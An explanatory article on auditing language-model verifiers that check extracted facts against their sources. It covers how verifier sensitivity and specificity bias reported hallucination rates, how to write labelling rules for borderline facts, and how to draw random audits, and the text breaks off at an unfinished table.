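# Language models as verifiers of extracted facts: auditing the verifier and bounding the error of hallucination rates

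## How a language model verifies extracted facts, and how its errors enter the hallucination rate

In work with documents, a hallucination is a statement that a language model attributes to a source that does not support it. A system's hallucination rate is the share of its statements that are hallucinations. The rate matters for programs that extract dates, amounts and findings from contracts, medical guidelines or company filings, and for assistants that answer questions from such texts, because a wrong amount usually looks no different from a correct one.

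People can measure the hallucination rate by hand, by looking up each statement in the source and counting the failures, but this is slow. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about $4 for each machine-written biography that their annotators checked, because an average biography held between 26 and 41 separate facts. Most evaluations therefore give the checking to a second language model, the verifier (also called a "judge" or "autograder"). The verifier receives some evidence and one extracted fact, which is a single checkable statement that a model has drawn from a source or that a program has split out of a model's answer. It then either accepts the fact or flags it as unsupported.

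The flag rate is the share of facts that the verifier flags as unsupported. Authors often publish it as the "hallucination rate", but it can differ from the true share of unsupported facts when the verifier makes mistakes. One can calculate the size and direction of the difference from the flag rate and the verifier's error rates on unsupported and supported facts.

### From a document to a rate

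Min and colleagues set out the basic design in 2023. Their method splits a text into short statements that each carry one piece of information, checks each statement against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that pass. In 2024, Wei and colleagues replaced the fixed source with web search in SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which runs five searches for each fact before giving a verdict.

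An invented source illustrates the steps: "On 4 March the council approved the repair of Mill Bridge. It set aside €1.8 million for the work and €0.3 million as a reserve. The contractor starts in June 2027." A language model summarises it as follows: "The council approved the repair of Mill Bridge on 4 March, set aside €2.1 million in total, and expects the contractor to finish in June 2027."

The pipeline begins by splitting the summary into single facts, usually with another call to a language model:

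- The council approved the repair of Mill Bridge on 4 March.
- The council set aside €2.1 million in total for the repair of Mill Bridge.
- The contractor will finish the repair of Mill Bridge in June 2027.

Each fact has to make sense on its own, so the splitter writes out "the repair of Mill Bridge" where the summary left it implicit. A system that fills in database fields can skip this step, since each field already holds one fact.

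Next the verifier needs evidence. With a source this short, it can have the whole text. With a filing of two hundred pages, a retrieval program picks out the passages most similar to the fact, and if it picks the wrong ones, even a good verifier may give the wrong verdict. *SAFEPASSAGE* (Barrow, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which works on legal documents, instead requires the extracting model to copy out the passage it relied on. A string-matching program then looks for that passage in the document. Requiring an exact match proved too strict, because even the best models silently corrected scanning errors, spelling and capitals, and so failed for 5 to 10% of passages. The program therefore accepts alignments in which at least 60% of the characters match.

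Suppose the verifier correctly accepts the approval on 4 March. It flags the €2.1 million because that figure does not appear in the source, although €1.8 million and €0.3 million add up to it. It also accepts the finish in June 2027 because the contractor and the date both appear in the source, although June 2027 is when the work starts.

The last step is to divide the number of flagged facts by the total. The verifier flagged one fact out of three, so the flag rate is 33%. One of the three facts is actually unsupported, so the hallucination rate is also 33%. The published number would be exactly right even though the verifier was wrong about two of the three facts. With three facts this is luck, but with ten thousand one can calculate how far wrong flags and missed errors offset each other.

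A verifier's results depend heavily on how the developers word its instruction. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited AI scribes, which are programs that draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. They had a model review the same 1,295 candidate errors in those notes twice, with the same evidence and settings. The model upheld 9.3% of the candidates under a strict instruction to reject a candidate error wherever rejecting it was at all defensible, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction. Suspected errors are harder to judge than a random batch of facts, so the difference would probably be smaller on ordinary output.

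### Two pipelines in use

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built a recent version of this design in *HALLUHARD*. They gave a range of language models questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, and required a citation for every factual claim. They checked individual facts in the first three subjects but judged code one whole response at a time. For the fact-by-fact checks, an extractor picks out the claims that carry both a citation and some content attributed to the cited work. A planning model writes search queries, collects five candidate sources per round, and stops once it judges the evidence sufficient, after five rounds at most. The pipeline then opens the full text of selected sources, including PDFs, whereas SAFE used only search-engine snippets. It keeps the most relevant blocks, up to roughly 1,500 words.

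The verifier, a version of GPT-5-mini that reasons before it answers, checks whether the work cited for each claim exists as cited and whether it contains what the claim attributes to it. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of "extracted and verifiable claims", so it excludes claims that were not extracted or could not be verified.

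Fan and colleagues checked their verifier against people. Two postgraduate students spent around ten hours labelling about 120 claims from ten responses. The verifier matched their consensus on 97.0% of reference verdicts and 87.9% of content verdicts. The students matched each other on 92.5% of content verdicts, so some of the verifier's shortfall comes from cases on which careful people also disagree.

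*FinReflectKG* (Dimino, Arun and colleagues, 2025) extracts facts from the annual reports that large US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "OpenAI – Signed – $1B deal", so it needs no splitting. The evidence is the stretch of text from which the triple came. The verifier, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, returns 1 or 0 for faithfulness, then a justification of at most fifteen words. If the text reports a deal between OpenAI and Microsoft, the verifier gives the triple "OpenAI – Buy – Microsoft" a 0. The score is the average over all triples, which is 87.25% for the simplest extraction method, or a flag rate of 12.75%.

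Dimino and colleagues also instruct the verifier to return 0 whenever it is uncertain, because language models tend to be lenient judges. This rule should help the verifier catch more unsupported triples, but it should also make it flag more sound ones. If most triples are sound, the second effect can easily outweigh the first. The sizes of these effects are unknown because Dimino and colleagues don't compare the verdicts with human labels, even though they conclude that such protocols are a reliable alternative to human annotation. They also use a $2 billion deal where the text has $1 billion as an example of a failure of "precision", which is a separate score, so a wrong amount may not always lower the faithfulness score.

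### Two kinds of error, and the rates built on them

In a larger invented example, a system extracts 10,000 facts, of which 500 are unsupported. The verifier flags 400 of those 500 and wrongly flags 475 of the 9,500 supported facts.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Supported | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

Dividing along the rows gives the two probabilities that describe the verifier:

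- **Sensitivity** is the probability that the verifier flags an unsupported fact: 400 / 500 = 80%.
- **Specificity** is the probability that it accepts a supported fact: 9,025 / 9,500 = 95%.

Dividing down the columns gives two rates that describe its verdicts:

- **Flag precision** is the share of flagged facts that are truly unsupported: 400 / 875 = 46%.
- **The miss rate among accepted facts** is the share of accepted facts that are truly unsupported: 100 / 9,125 = 1.1%.

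The hallucination rate is 500 / 10,000 = 5%, while the flag rate is 875 / 10,000 = 8.75%. Reporting the flag rate as the hallucination rate would overstate the hallucination rate by 75%.

When 5% of extracted facts are unsupported, a verifier with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity is wrong about more than half of its flags. Supported facts outnumber unsupported ones nineteen to one, so the 5% of supported facts that it wrongly flags outnumber the 80% of unsupported facts that it correctly flags. Flag precision therefore depends on the hallucination rate of the system under test as well as on the verifier. With the same sensitivity and specificity, flag precision rises to 80% at a hallucination rate of 20% and drops to 14% at a rate of 1%.

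Figures like these do occur in practice. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, ran a pipeline that checks claims about heart disease against the guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology, and then examined every flag by hand. Of 606 flagged claims, 284 were true hallucinations, a flag precision of 47%. A physician also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. From those, Masimov and colleagues estimate a miss rate among accepted claims of 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. (A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true value a stated share of the time.)

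Papers name these rates differently. Barrow and colleagues report a "recall" of 0.782 and a "precision" of 0.878 for a language model that looks for hallucinated extractions. These are sensitivity and flag precision in the vocabulary above. They do not report specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats "correct" as the positive class, so its "sensitivity" is what we call specificity, and its "specificity" is what we call sensitivity. A reader who compares numbers across papers without checking the definitions can swap the two errors.

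Many papers report none of these rates and give only the agreement between the verifier and people. In the example, the verifier is right about 400 + 9,025 facts, so agreement is 94%, but a program that accepted every fact would reach 95%. Agreement also doesn't show how many of the errors are wrong flags and how many are missed unsupported facts. The verifier is wrong about 575 facts. If all 575 errors were wrong flags, agreement would be the same but the flag rate would be 10.75%. If the verifier missed all 500 unsupported facts and flagged 75 sound ones, agreement would again be the same, but the flag rate would be 0.75%.

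The same limit applies to the 87.9% that Fan and colleagues report, and to SAFE, whose verdicts matched the majority of three annotators on 84.48% of facts in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025). These figures show how many mistakes the verifier makes, but interpreting a hallucination rate also requires knowing how many of them are false claims accepted and how many are true claims rejected.

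### The flag-rate equation

Write h for the hallucination rate. Flags come from two groups of facts. A share h of all facts is unsupported, and the verifier flags these with a probability equal to its sensitivity. The remaining share, 1 − h, is supported, and the verifier flags these with probability 1 − specificity. Adding the two gives

flag rate = h × sensitivity + (1 − h) × (1 − specificity).

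In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.04 + 0.0475 = 8.75%. Lee and colleagues give the same relation in terms of accuracy. Replacing their accuracy with 1 − h and swapping the two probabilities gives the form used here.

Collecting the terms with h shows a straight line:

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + h × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The line starts at 1 − specificity, so this verifier would flag 5% of the facts extracted by a system that never hallucinated. The line's slope, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. In the example J is 0.75, so each additional percentage point of real hallucination adds only 0.75 points to the flag rate. Because the flag rate starts above the true rate and rises more slowly, the two are equal at one point.

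The crossing lies where the flag rate equals h. Setting the two equal and simplifying leaves

h × (1 − sensitivity) = (1 − h) × (1 − specificity).

On the left is the share of all facts that the verifier misses, on the right the share that it wrongly flags. The errors cancel when these are the same size. Solving for h gives the cancellation point:

h = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)].

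For the verifier in the example, the flag rate equals the true hallucination rate when the true rate is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%. The flag rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above 20%.

| True hallucination rate | Flag rate | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00% | +5.00 |
| 1% | 5.75% | +4.75 |
| 5% | 8.75% | +3.75 |
| 20% | 20.00% | 0 |
| 40% | 35.00% | −5.00 |
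| 60% | 50.00% | −10.00 |

Lee and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with a weaker verifier. Its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 90%, so the cancellation point is 25%.

When a system hallucinates rarely, the accuracy of its measured hallucination rate depends more on the verifier's specificity than on its sensitivity. If the developers of the example's verifier raise its sensitivity from 80% to 100%, it catches every unsupported fact, but the flag rate rises from 8.75% to 9.75%, further from the true 5%, because missed facts no longer offset some of the wrong flags. If they instead leave sensitivity at 80% and raise specificity from 95% to 99%, the flag rate falls to 4.95%. The verifier still misses a fifth of the unsupported facts, so sensitivity remains important for finding individual errors.

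In 2023, Min and colleagues compared a verifier built on ChatGPT with one that combined a small LLaMA model and a check on word probabilities. On biographies written by ChatGPT, the ChatGPT verifier was clearly better at identifying unsupported facts. It scored 80.2 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and flag precision, while the LLaMA verifier scored 70.5. Yet the ChatGPT verifier's total was 6.8 points away from the human result, and the LLaMA verifier's was 0.4 points away. Most of the ChatGPT verifier's mistakes were unsupported facts that it accepted, and these pushed the total in the same direction. The LLaMA verifier made more mistakes, but they went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

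The verifier's rate was further from the human rate on other systems. On biographies from PerplexityAI, a system with web search, the same LLaMA verifier flagged 38.4% of facts, 9.9 points above the human count of 28.5%. For ChatGPT, the human figure had been 41.7% and the verifier's 41.3%. The equation predicts this pattern if the verifier's errors cancel at a rate near 41%. But a third system, InstructGPT, does not fit. Its human figure was 57.5% and the verifier's was 58.9%, so the verifier's figure rose more from ChatGPT to InstructGPT than the human one did. This cannot happen if sensitivity and specificity are constant, because J is never above 1. Sampling noise aside, the verifier's error probabilities must have differed between systems. The equation holds exactly for any one set of facts, given the verifier's sensitivity and specificity on that set, but using it to predict the rate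 on another set requires assuming that they stay the same.

There is a quicker way to see the direction of the error when counts are available: the number of flags exceeds the number of unsupported facts by the wrong flags minus the misses. In the invented example that is 475 − 100 = 375. In the cardiology pipeline the wrong flags number 606 − 284 = 322, and the estimated misses among the 14,274 accepted claims number 452, with an interval from 95 to 963. Masimov and colleagues conclude that an evaluation that trusted the verifier would overstate the detected hallucinations about twofold. This is true of the flagged claims. It does not follow for the rate, since the misses may well outnumber the wrong flags, in which case the flag rate would be too low. The interval is wide enough to leave both directions open. (Of the 322, moreover, 87 were claims that agreed with another source or another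 version of the guideline, and whether to count those as wrong flags is a question of definition.)

Fan and colleagues publish hallucination rates that start at about 30% for the best configuration, far above the 5% in the example. Whether these rates are too high or too low depends on that verifier's cancellation point, which cannot be determined from its agreement figures. An audit, in which people label a sample of facts to measure the verifier's errors, can supply the missing probabilities. Solving the equation for h then corrects the rate.

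### Errors that arise outside the verdict

The equation covers only the facts the verifier received, in the form it received them. It does not account for the many errors that can occur earlier.

In *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators checked 451 facts that SAFE's splitter had produced from model answers. One answer said the price of gold could drop by 20 to 50% or more if demand for gold as jewelry disappeared. The splitter kept the drop but left out the condition. A verifier that flags the shortened statement is correct, but the flag still counts against a system that never made that claim. The annotators found 12.68% of the facts incomplete, and 51% of those, or about 6.5% of all facts, had lost a condition. If the hallucination rate being measured is 5%, the share of facts that lost a condition is larger than that rate, although the verifier will not flag every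 such fact.

Splitters can also omit facts. Liu and colleagues counted 1.24 missing facts per response, compared with an average of 24.5 extracted. The missing facts were mostly relations between sentences, such as one event causing another. If the system got an omitted cause wrong, the verifier would miss the error because it never checks that claim.

More recent checks found fewer extraction errors. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) includes a manual review of 410 facts from 15 responses, which found one fact that misstated the response, 13 that were hard to interpret without context, and three that were missing. Fan and colleagues found that, on ten responses, their extractor missed none of the claims their human annotators had found and produced one claim it should not have. The difference from the earlier figures may be due as much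 to the material as to progress. Liu and colleagues used real user prompts, whose answers contain many conditions and comparisons, and they looked specifically for lost conditions. Anyone with their own pipeline would do better to read fifty split facts next to the original text than to rely on either set of figures. *PROBE*, a benchmark of 12,000 test cases, applies the same idea on a larger scale. It scores splitting, finding evidence, evaluating evidence and locating the hallucination as separate steps, so that a failure in one is not mistaken for a failure in another.

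The remaining source of error is the treatment of facts that nobody can check. Someone has to decide whether such a fact counts as an error, counts as sound, or leaves the calculation, and published pipelines differ on this:

- In the pipeline of Fan and colleagues, a claim without a citation never enters the count, because the extractor passes over it. If a source will not open, their prompt for legal cases instructs the verifier to answer that there is no hallucination.
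- Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, do nearly the opposite for answers to veterinary questions: a passage without any citation gets a support score of zero, with no call to the verifier at all. They also decline to filter out claims that look uncheckable or uninformative, because in medicine a filter may remove something that matters.
- Masimov and colleagues count a verdict of "unverifiable" as acceptance.
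- The formula in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) removes excluded claims from the denominator. It keeps overstated claims in the denominator but leaves them out of the hallucination count, so more overstatement means a lower hallucination rate.
- *VISTA*, a method for checking conversations, sorts unverifiable statements into categories of their own, such as subjective statements and statements that lack evidence, where some older metrics simply treat them as errors.

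How much the treatment of unverifiable facts matters depends on how many there are. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports 85,022 claims, of which 77,293 were supported, 5,540 hallucinated and 2,189 unverifiable. With the same verdicts, the hallucination rate is 6.5% if the unverifiable claims are treated as sound, 6.7% if they are left out, and 9.1% if they are counted as hallucinations.

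The effect can be much larger, as in the original FActScore results. Min and colleagues' annotators could label a fact "irrelevant" if it had nothing to do with the person in the biography or depended on an earlier unsupported claim. For PerplexityAI, 64.9% of the labels were "supported", 11.1% "not supported" and 14.8% "irrelevant"; the rest were refusals to answer, which the score leaves out. The published score of 71.5% can be reproduced only by keeping the irrelevant facts in the denominator, which counts them as failures and gives a failure rate of 28.5%. Excluding them lowers the rate to 14.6%.

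## Deciding what counts as supported and obtaining human labels

An audit compares a verifier's verdicts with human labels, so the annotators need a shared definition of "supported" before they start. Without one, two careful annotators can label the same fact differently, and the audit will count some of their disagreement as verifier errors. Writing the definition later is little better, because someone who settles doubtful cases after seeing the verdicts, or after working out how each case changes the published rate, can lean towards the convenient answer without noticing.

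The same rule should also be in the verifier's instruction. If annotators accept rounded numbers and the instruction forbids them, the measured specificity will be low even when the verifier follows its instruction perfectly.

### A rule for borderline facts

As a starting test, an extracted fact is unsupported if it could be false while everything in the source is true. This settles most cases, but some kinds of fact need a further decision. The Mill Bridge notice, which sets aside €1.8 million for the work and €0.3 million as a reserve, can illustrate them with a few invented additions.

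Suppose a model extracts "The council set aside €2 million for the work". Someone auditing news summaries would probably accept this as rounding, but someone auditing a database of contract amounts would not. The rule should therefore give a tolerance, such as accepting a number if the source's figure rounds to it at the precision shown. The rule should also say whether simple inferences count as support. Kartáč and colleagues told their veterinary annotators to accept a claim if the excerpts support it or if a reader can reasonably infer it from them, and under that instruction the total of €2.1 million is supported.

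Facts are harder to label when the source only implies a name. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han et al., 2025) describes a news item in which the right label depends on whether "United" and "Red Devils" are the same football club. Both names refer to the same club, but an annotator who doesn't follow football may not know that. One workable rule lets annotators look up what a name refers to, but not whether the statement about it is true.

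The second half of that rule matters because a statement can be true and still be missing from the source. If Mill Bridge was built in 1874 but the notice doesn't give the date, a model that attributes the date to the notice has hallucinated. Kartáč and colleagues therefore had their annotators ignore whether a claim was correct. A source that supports a claim may also be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, as Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact*. A hallucination rate does not measure that problem, and annotators who try to correct for it will mix flaws in the source with hallucinations by the model.

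Suppose the notice said that the contractor would start in June 2027 if a river permit arrived in time. The extracted fact "The contractor starts in June 2027" omits that condition. If the permit arrived late, the fact would be false but the notice would still be true, so the fact is unsupported. Annotators should label the fact as the verifier received it and note separately if the splitter dropped the condition.

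Finally, if the council raises the budget in May, a fact taken from the March notice will agree with one version of the record and contradict another, so the rule has to specify which version counts. In the cardiology pipeline of Masimov and colleagues, flag precision would rise from 47% to 61% if the 87 flagged claims that matched only another source or guideline version were counted as hallucinations.

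### Collapsing grades into two classes

Annotators often find two classes too coarse, and a finer scale preserves information that the audit may need later. Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, used four grades to audit relations that their system had extracted from articles. Each relation consists of a head, a relation and a tail, and they graded each of these elements against the passage it came from:

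- Fully grounded: the passage supports the element explicitly and accurately.
- Over-generalized: the element is correct, but broader or less specific than the passage.
- Distorted: the content is in the passage, but its meaning has changed, for instance because a condition is gone.
- Hallucinated: the passage contains no basis for the element.

In total, 192 elements from 64 relations were graded: 165 were fully grounded, 15 over-generalized, 8 distorted and 4 hallucinated. Calculating sensitivity and specificity requires reducing these grades to supported and unsupported. The unsupported rate is 2.1% if only hallucinated elements count as unsupported and 14.1% if over-generalized and distorted elements count too, an almost sevenfold difference.

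| Grades counted as unsupported | Elements | Share of 192 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 4 | 2.1% |
| Hallucinated and distorted | 12 | 6.3% |
| Everything except fully grounded | 27 | 14.1% |

If the test is whether a fact could be false while the source is true, the middle row is the best choice. By Abolhasani and colleagues' definition, an over-generalized element is still correct, whereas a distorted one may not be. A buyer who needs exact part numbers might reasonably prefer the bottom row, but the choice should be made before anyone starts counting.

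The unit matters as well. If a relation fails whenever any of its three elements is less than fully grounded, then between 13 and 27 of the 64 relations fail, depending on how the faults overlap. That is 20% to 42%, where the same strict standard gave 14.1% of elements. (None of these figures estimates the quality of the whole graph. Half the sampled relations came from failed fact checks, although 91.4% of the checks on those articles succeeded.)

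Annotators should also judge one fact at a time. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) reports that they tend to forgive an isolated error when they give a single label to a longer text. The study took summaries from four collections that people had labelled faithful but in which five language models all flagged at least one sentence. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences against the source and found 61 unfaithful. People had also accepted some individual sentences that contained an unsupported smaller claim.

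### Mistakes and ambiguity in published labels

Seo and colleagues looked for bad labels in 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks. Each item consists of a document, a statement and a human label. Four language models judged every item. The researchers kept the items on which at least one model contradicted the human label, then dropped those where any of three further model judges found fault with the reasoning. That left 344 items for people to inspect.

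Two annotators read each item with the model's reasoning and judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. This took about four minutes per item. They agreed on only 52.4% of items in the first round, so they reviewed many of the disagreements to separate mistakes from real ambiguity. In the end, they judged 117 items mislabelled and 159 ambiguous, and attributed the other 68 to model errors. Of the 185 unambiguous items, the model was right and the published label wrong in 117.

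Of the ambiguous items, 38% had a document that was incomplete or only hinted at the answer, and 30% had wording with more than one meaning. Another 20% required outside knowledge, and 10% depended on numerical precision. A written rule can settle most cases of the last two kinds in advance, but it helps less with a vague sentence.

Cleaning the labels changed the ranking of verifiers. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second to fifth of nine. Its score (the average of its F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements) rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but the score of o1, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, rose from 72.7 to 85.4.

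Part of this reversal probably comes from how Seo and colleagues selected the items. An item reached the annotators only if at least one of four general-purpose language models had contradicted its label, so every correction moved a label towards such a model's verdict. If all four models agreed with a wrong label, the annotators never saw it. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but the remaining general-purpose models may well have similar tendencies, whereas MiniCheck was trained differently. On the 159 ambiguous items, scored against the original labels, o1 reached 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9, while random guessing would give about 50. We would expect scores this low on items chosen because models contradicted their labels.

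The study shows that label errors are common enough to reorder close competitors, but it does not establish MiniCheck's proper rank. The 117 and 159 items, 16% of the total, also do not give an error rate for the original benchmarks. Seo and colleagues warn against reading them that way, partly because they had already filtered out many unclear statements and had not inspected the rest.

### Facts with more than one reasonable answer

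Even after two annotators have read the source carefully, it can remain unclear whether the source supports a fact. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate if some items have several correct answers. It distinguishes a forced choice, in which the rater picks one option, from a response set, in which the rater marks every option that seems reasonable. Two raters who each find both "supported" and "unsupported" reasonable can still give opposite forced-choice answers, because one marks doubtful facts as unsupported and the other marks them as supported.

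Forcing a label on open facts can make the better verifier look worse. Suppose an audit has 400 facts, of which 40 are open. Verifier A makes 12 mistakes on the 360 clear facts and happens to match the annotators on all 40 open ones. Verifier B makes 4 mistakes on the clear facts but disagrees with the annotators on 20 of the open ones. With forced labels, A agrees with the annotators on 388 of the 400 facts (97%) and B on 376 (94%). On the clear facts alone, A is wrong 3.3% of the time and B 1.1%.

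Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, fluency and factual consistency, by asking commercial models questions in both forms. The models differed widely in how they resolved doubt. One task was to estimate the share of summaries that were fluent, a proportion like a hallucination rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked best on one common measure of agreement with forced human labels, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, reports that standard validation can select judges that perform up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

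The datasets in these experiments contained only forced choices, so the human response sets were simulated, and the size of the effect depends on assumptions about how people resolve doubt. Fluency is also a vaguer property than support by a source. A good rule for borderline facts should reduce the distortion but will not remove it.

Their first recommendation is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option. In an audit of extracted facts, this is a third label, "undecidable", for facts where the rule and the source together permit both answers. An organisation that already has forced labels can collect both kinds of answer for a small subset. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to select judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

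### A labelling procedure

Annotators should first try the rule on a few facts that will not be in the audit. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) did this when they checked the questions in their medical benchmark. Two annotators labelled ten questions and settled their disagreements before working independently. Disagreements at this stage usually reveal a gap in the rule, which is easy to fix before the real labelling begins.

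Two people then label every fact separately, without seeing the verifier's verdict. *PremiseCheck* (2026), a study of errors in reviews of scientific papers, is a good example. Two annotators classified 178 review comments that experts had judged incorrect. They did not see the language model's label, received the comments in different random orders, and could not discuss them until both had finished. They could also answer "unclear". They disagreed on 38 comments, but 21 of those disagreements involved the "unclear" label and only 17 were between the two substantive classes. A forced choice would have hidden this difference.

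Having two annotators label the facts separately exposes some errors better than others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes an annotator's stable tendencies, such as favouring one label, from lapses due to tiredness or a noisy room. Two annotators rarely lapse on the same fact, particularly if they work in different orders, so comparing their labels exposes most lapses. The comparison doesn't expose a tendency that both share, because it produces no disagreement.

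Each annotator should record the evidence for their label. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), annotators select up to three sentences that most strongly support or refute a claim. They also have separate boxes for sources that are unreadable and sources that are too technical for them to judge. These separate boxes are worth copying, because a better scan can fix the first problem and a specialist can resolve the second, but neither helps when a fact is truly undecidable. The scheme in *Where did you get that?* (2025) includes a class for partial support. When a statement is supposed to contain a single fact, this label often means that the splitter has left two facts in it.

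Agreement between annotators varies widely with the material. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), agreement was 86.1% when annotators verified claims against cited segments of a recording. In a study by Jung and colleagues, two medical experts sorted facts into supported, not supported and contradicted, and agreed on 69.1% of them. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.52 (0 is agreement at chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The language model tested in the study agreed with the experts on 69.5% of facts on average, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. This makes the model a plausible substitute for a second expert, but it does not show that either expert was right.

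When few facts are unsupported, raw agreement is as uninformative for annotators as it is for a verifier. Two people who each label a random 5% of facts as unsupported will agree on 90.5% of all facts. An audit report should therefore include kappa or, better, the full table of both annotators' labels.

A third person then adjudicates the disagreements, seeing both labels and the evidence for each. The original labels should be kept, because the final ones don't show how difficult the facts were to label. Facts that remain undecidable are reported separately. If an audit of 400 facts ends with 372 supported, 20 unsupported and 8 undecidable, the hallucination rate in the sample is between 5.0% and 7.0%, depending on how the undecidable facts are counted. At four minutes per label, the pace of Seo and colleagues, the two annotators would together need about 53 hours for such an audit, though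 ordinary facts should take less time than the disputed ones in that study.

There is evidence that showing the adjudicator a model's argument helps. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from long research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists were right about 60.8% of the hidden claims. After four rounds in which they ruled on evidence from models that disputed the existing labels, accuracy reached 90.9%. This task was much harder than checking a fact against one document, since the specialists had to search the wider literature, and four in five of the hidden claims were unsupported. The 60.8% is therefore a poor guide to human accuracy in an ordinary audit.

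However, this method has a drawback for measuring a verifier, because it re-examines only the labels that a model disagrees with. If the arguments come from the verifier under audit, each successful dispute improves that verifier's score, and the mistakes it shares with the annotators stay uncorrected. It is safer to take the arguments from a different model and to include some undisputed facts among the cases. The hidden claims are useful even without the disputes, because a few dozen facts with known answers give a direct estimate of how often the annotators are wrong.

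### What a 2% human error rate does to the result

Suppose the verifier in the example with 10,000 facts has a specificity of 98% instead of 95%, so it wrongly flags 190 of the 9,500 supported facts. It still catches 400 of the 500 unsupported ones. Suppose also that people label all 10,000 facts, which removes sampling noise, but get 200 of them (2%) wrong. How much harm these errors do depends on which facts are mislabeled.

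| Facts that people mislabel | Measured specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| A random 2% of supported and of unsupported facts | 97.9% | 58.2% | 6.8% |
| 200 unsupported facts, flagged at the usual 80% | 96.4% | 80.0% | 3.0% |
| 200 supported facts, including all 190 wrong flags | 100.0% | 84.3% | 7.0% |

Random labeling errors barely change the verifier's measured specificity but greatly lower its measured sensitivity. People mislabel 190 supported facts as unsupported, and the verifier correctly accepts nearly all of them, so these are wrongly counted as unsupported facts it missed.

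If people instead overlook 200 unsupported facts, the verifier flags 160 of them, and each of these correct flags is counted as an error. The 9,700 facts that people labelled supported then have 190 + 160 = 350 flags, so the apparent rate of wrong flags is 3.6%, almost double the true 2%. Even a perfect verifier would have a measured specificity of only 97.9% against these labels, so a measured value near 98% is not enough to tell a perfect verifier from a very good one.

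In the last row, people and the verifier reject the same supported facts, perhaps because both treat any rounded number as unsupported. The audit then counts the verifier's wrong flags as correct, so the verifier's specificity looks perfect.

Rechecking every fact on which the label and the verdict disagree would find about 194 of the 200 random errors and 160 of the 200 overlooked unsupported facts. In the last case, it would find only 10 of the 200 errors. The other 190 are among the 590 facts that both people and the verifier rejected, so the recheck should also include a random sample of those. In a sample of 50, about 16 would turn out to be supported, provided that the person checking them does not share the first annotators' habit.

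## Drawing a random audit and reading its result

Many papers include a single sentence to support their verifier, reporting that people checked about 100 of its verdicts and agreed with around 95% of them. For example, in *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a language model's internal states reveal faulty reasoning, so they had to sort the model's attempts at problems into correct and incorrect ones. A program compared each final answer with the answer key. Where it found a mismatch or an ambiguous answer, another model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, gave the verdict. Jiang and colleagues checked a random 100 of these verdicts by hand, agreed with more than 95%, and concluded that the verdicts are highly reliable.

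More than 95 out of 100 means at least 96. If the count was 96, the true agreement is probably between 90% and 99%. This limits how wrong a rate can be, because two sets of labels cannot give rates that differ by more than the share of items on which they disagree. If a judge disagrees with people on at most 10% of items, its rate will be within 10 percentage points of theirs. That margin is far too wide for a hallucination rate of 5%.

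The agreement also doesn't show that the judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many of the 100 attempts were correct. The judge mainly saw answers that had failed the comparison with the key, so most of them may well have been incorrect. If 96 of the 100 were incorrect, a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with people just as often.

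### One hundred random facts

To audit the verifier in the example with 10,000 facts, an auditor can number the facts and let a random number generator pick 100. The numbered list should contain exactly the facts that enter the published rate, so if the rate leaves out facts that nobody can check, the list should too. The auditor shouldn't just take the first 100 facts, or 100 from one convenient document, because they may be easier or harder than the rest. The auditor should also keep facts that turn out to be tedious to label, since the verifier may have had trouble with them too.

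With a hallucination rate of 5%, the sample will contain five unsupported facts on average. A typical result looks like this:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
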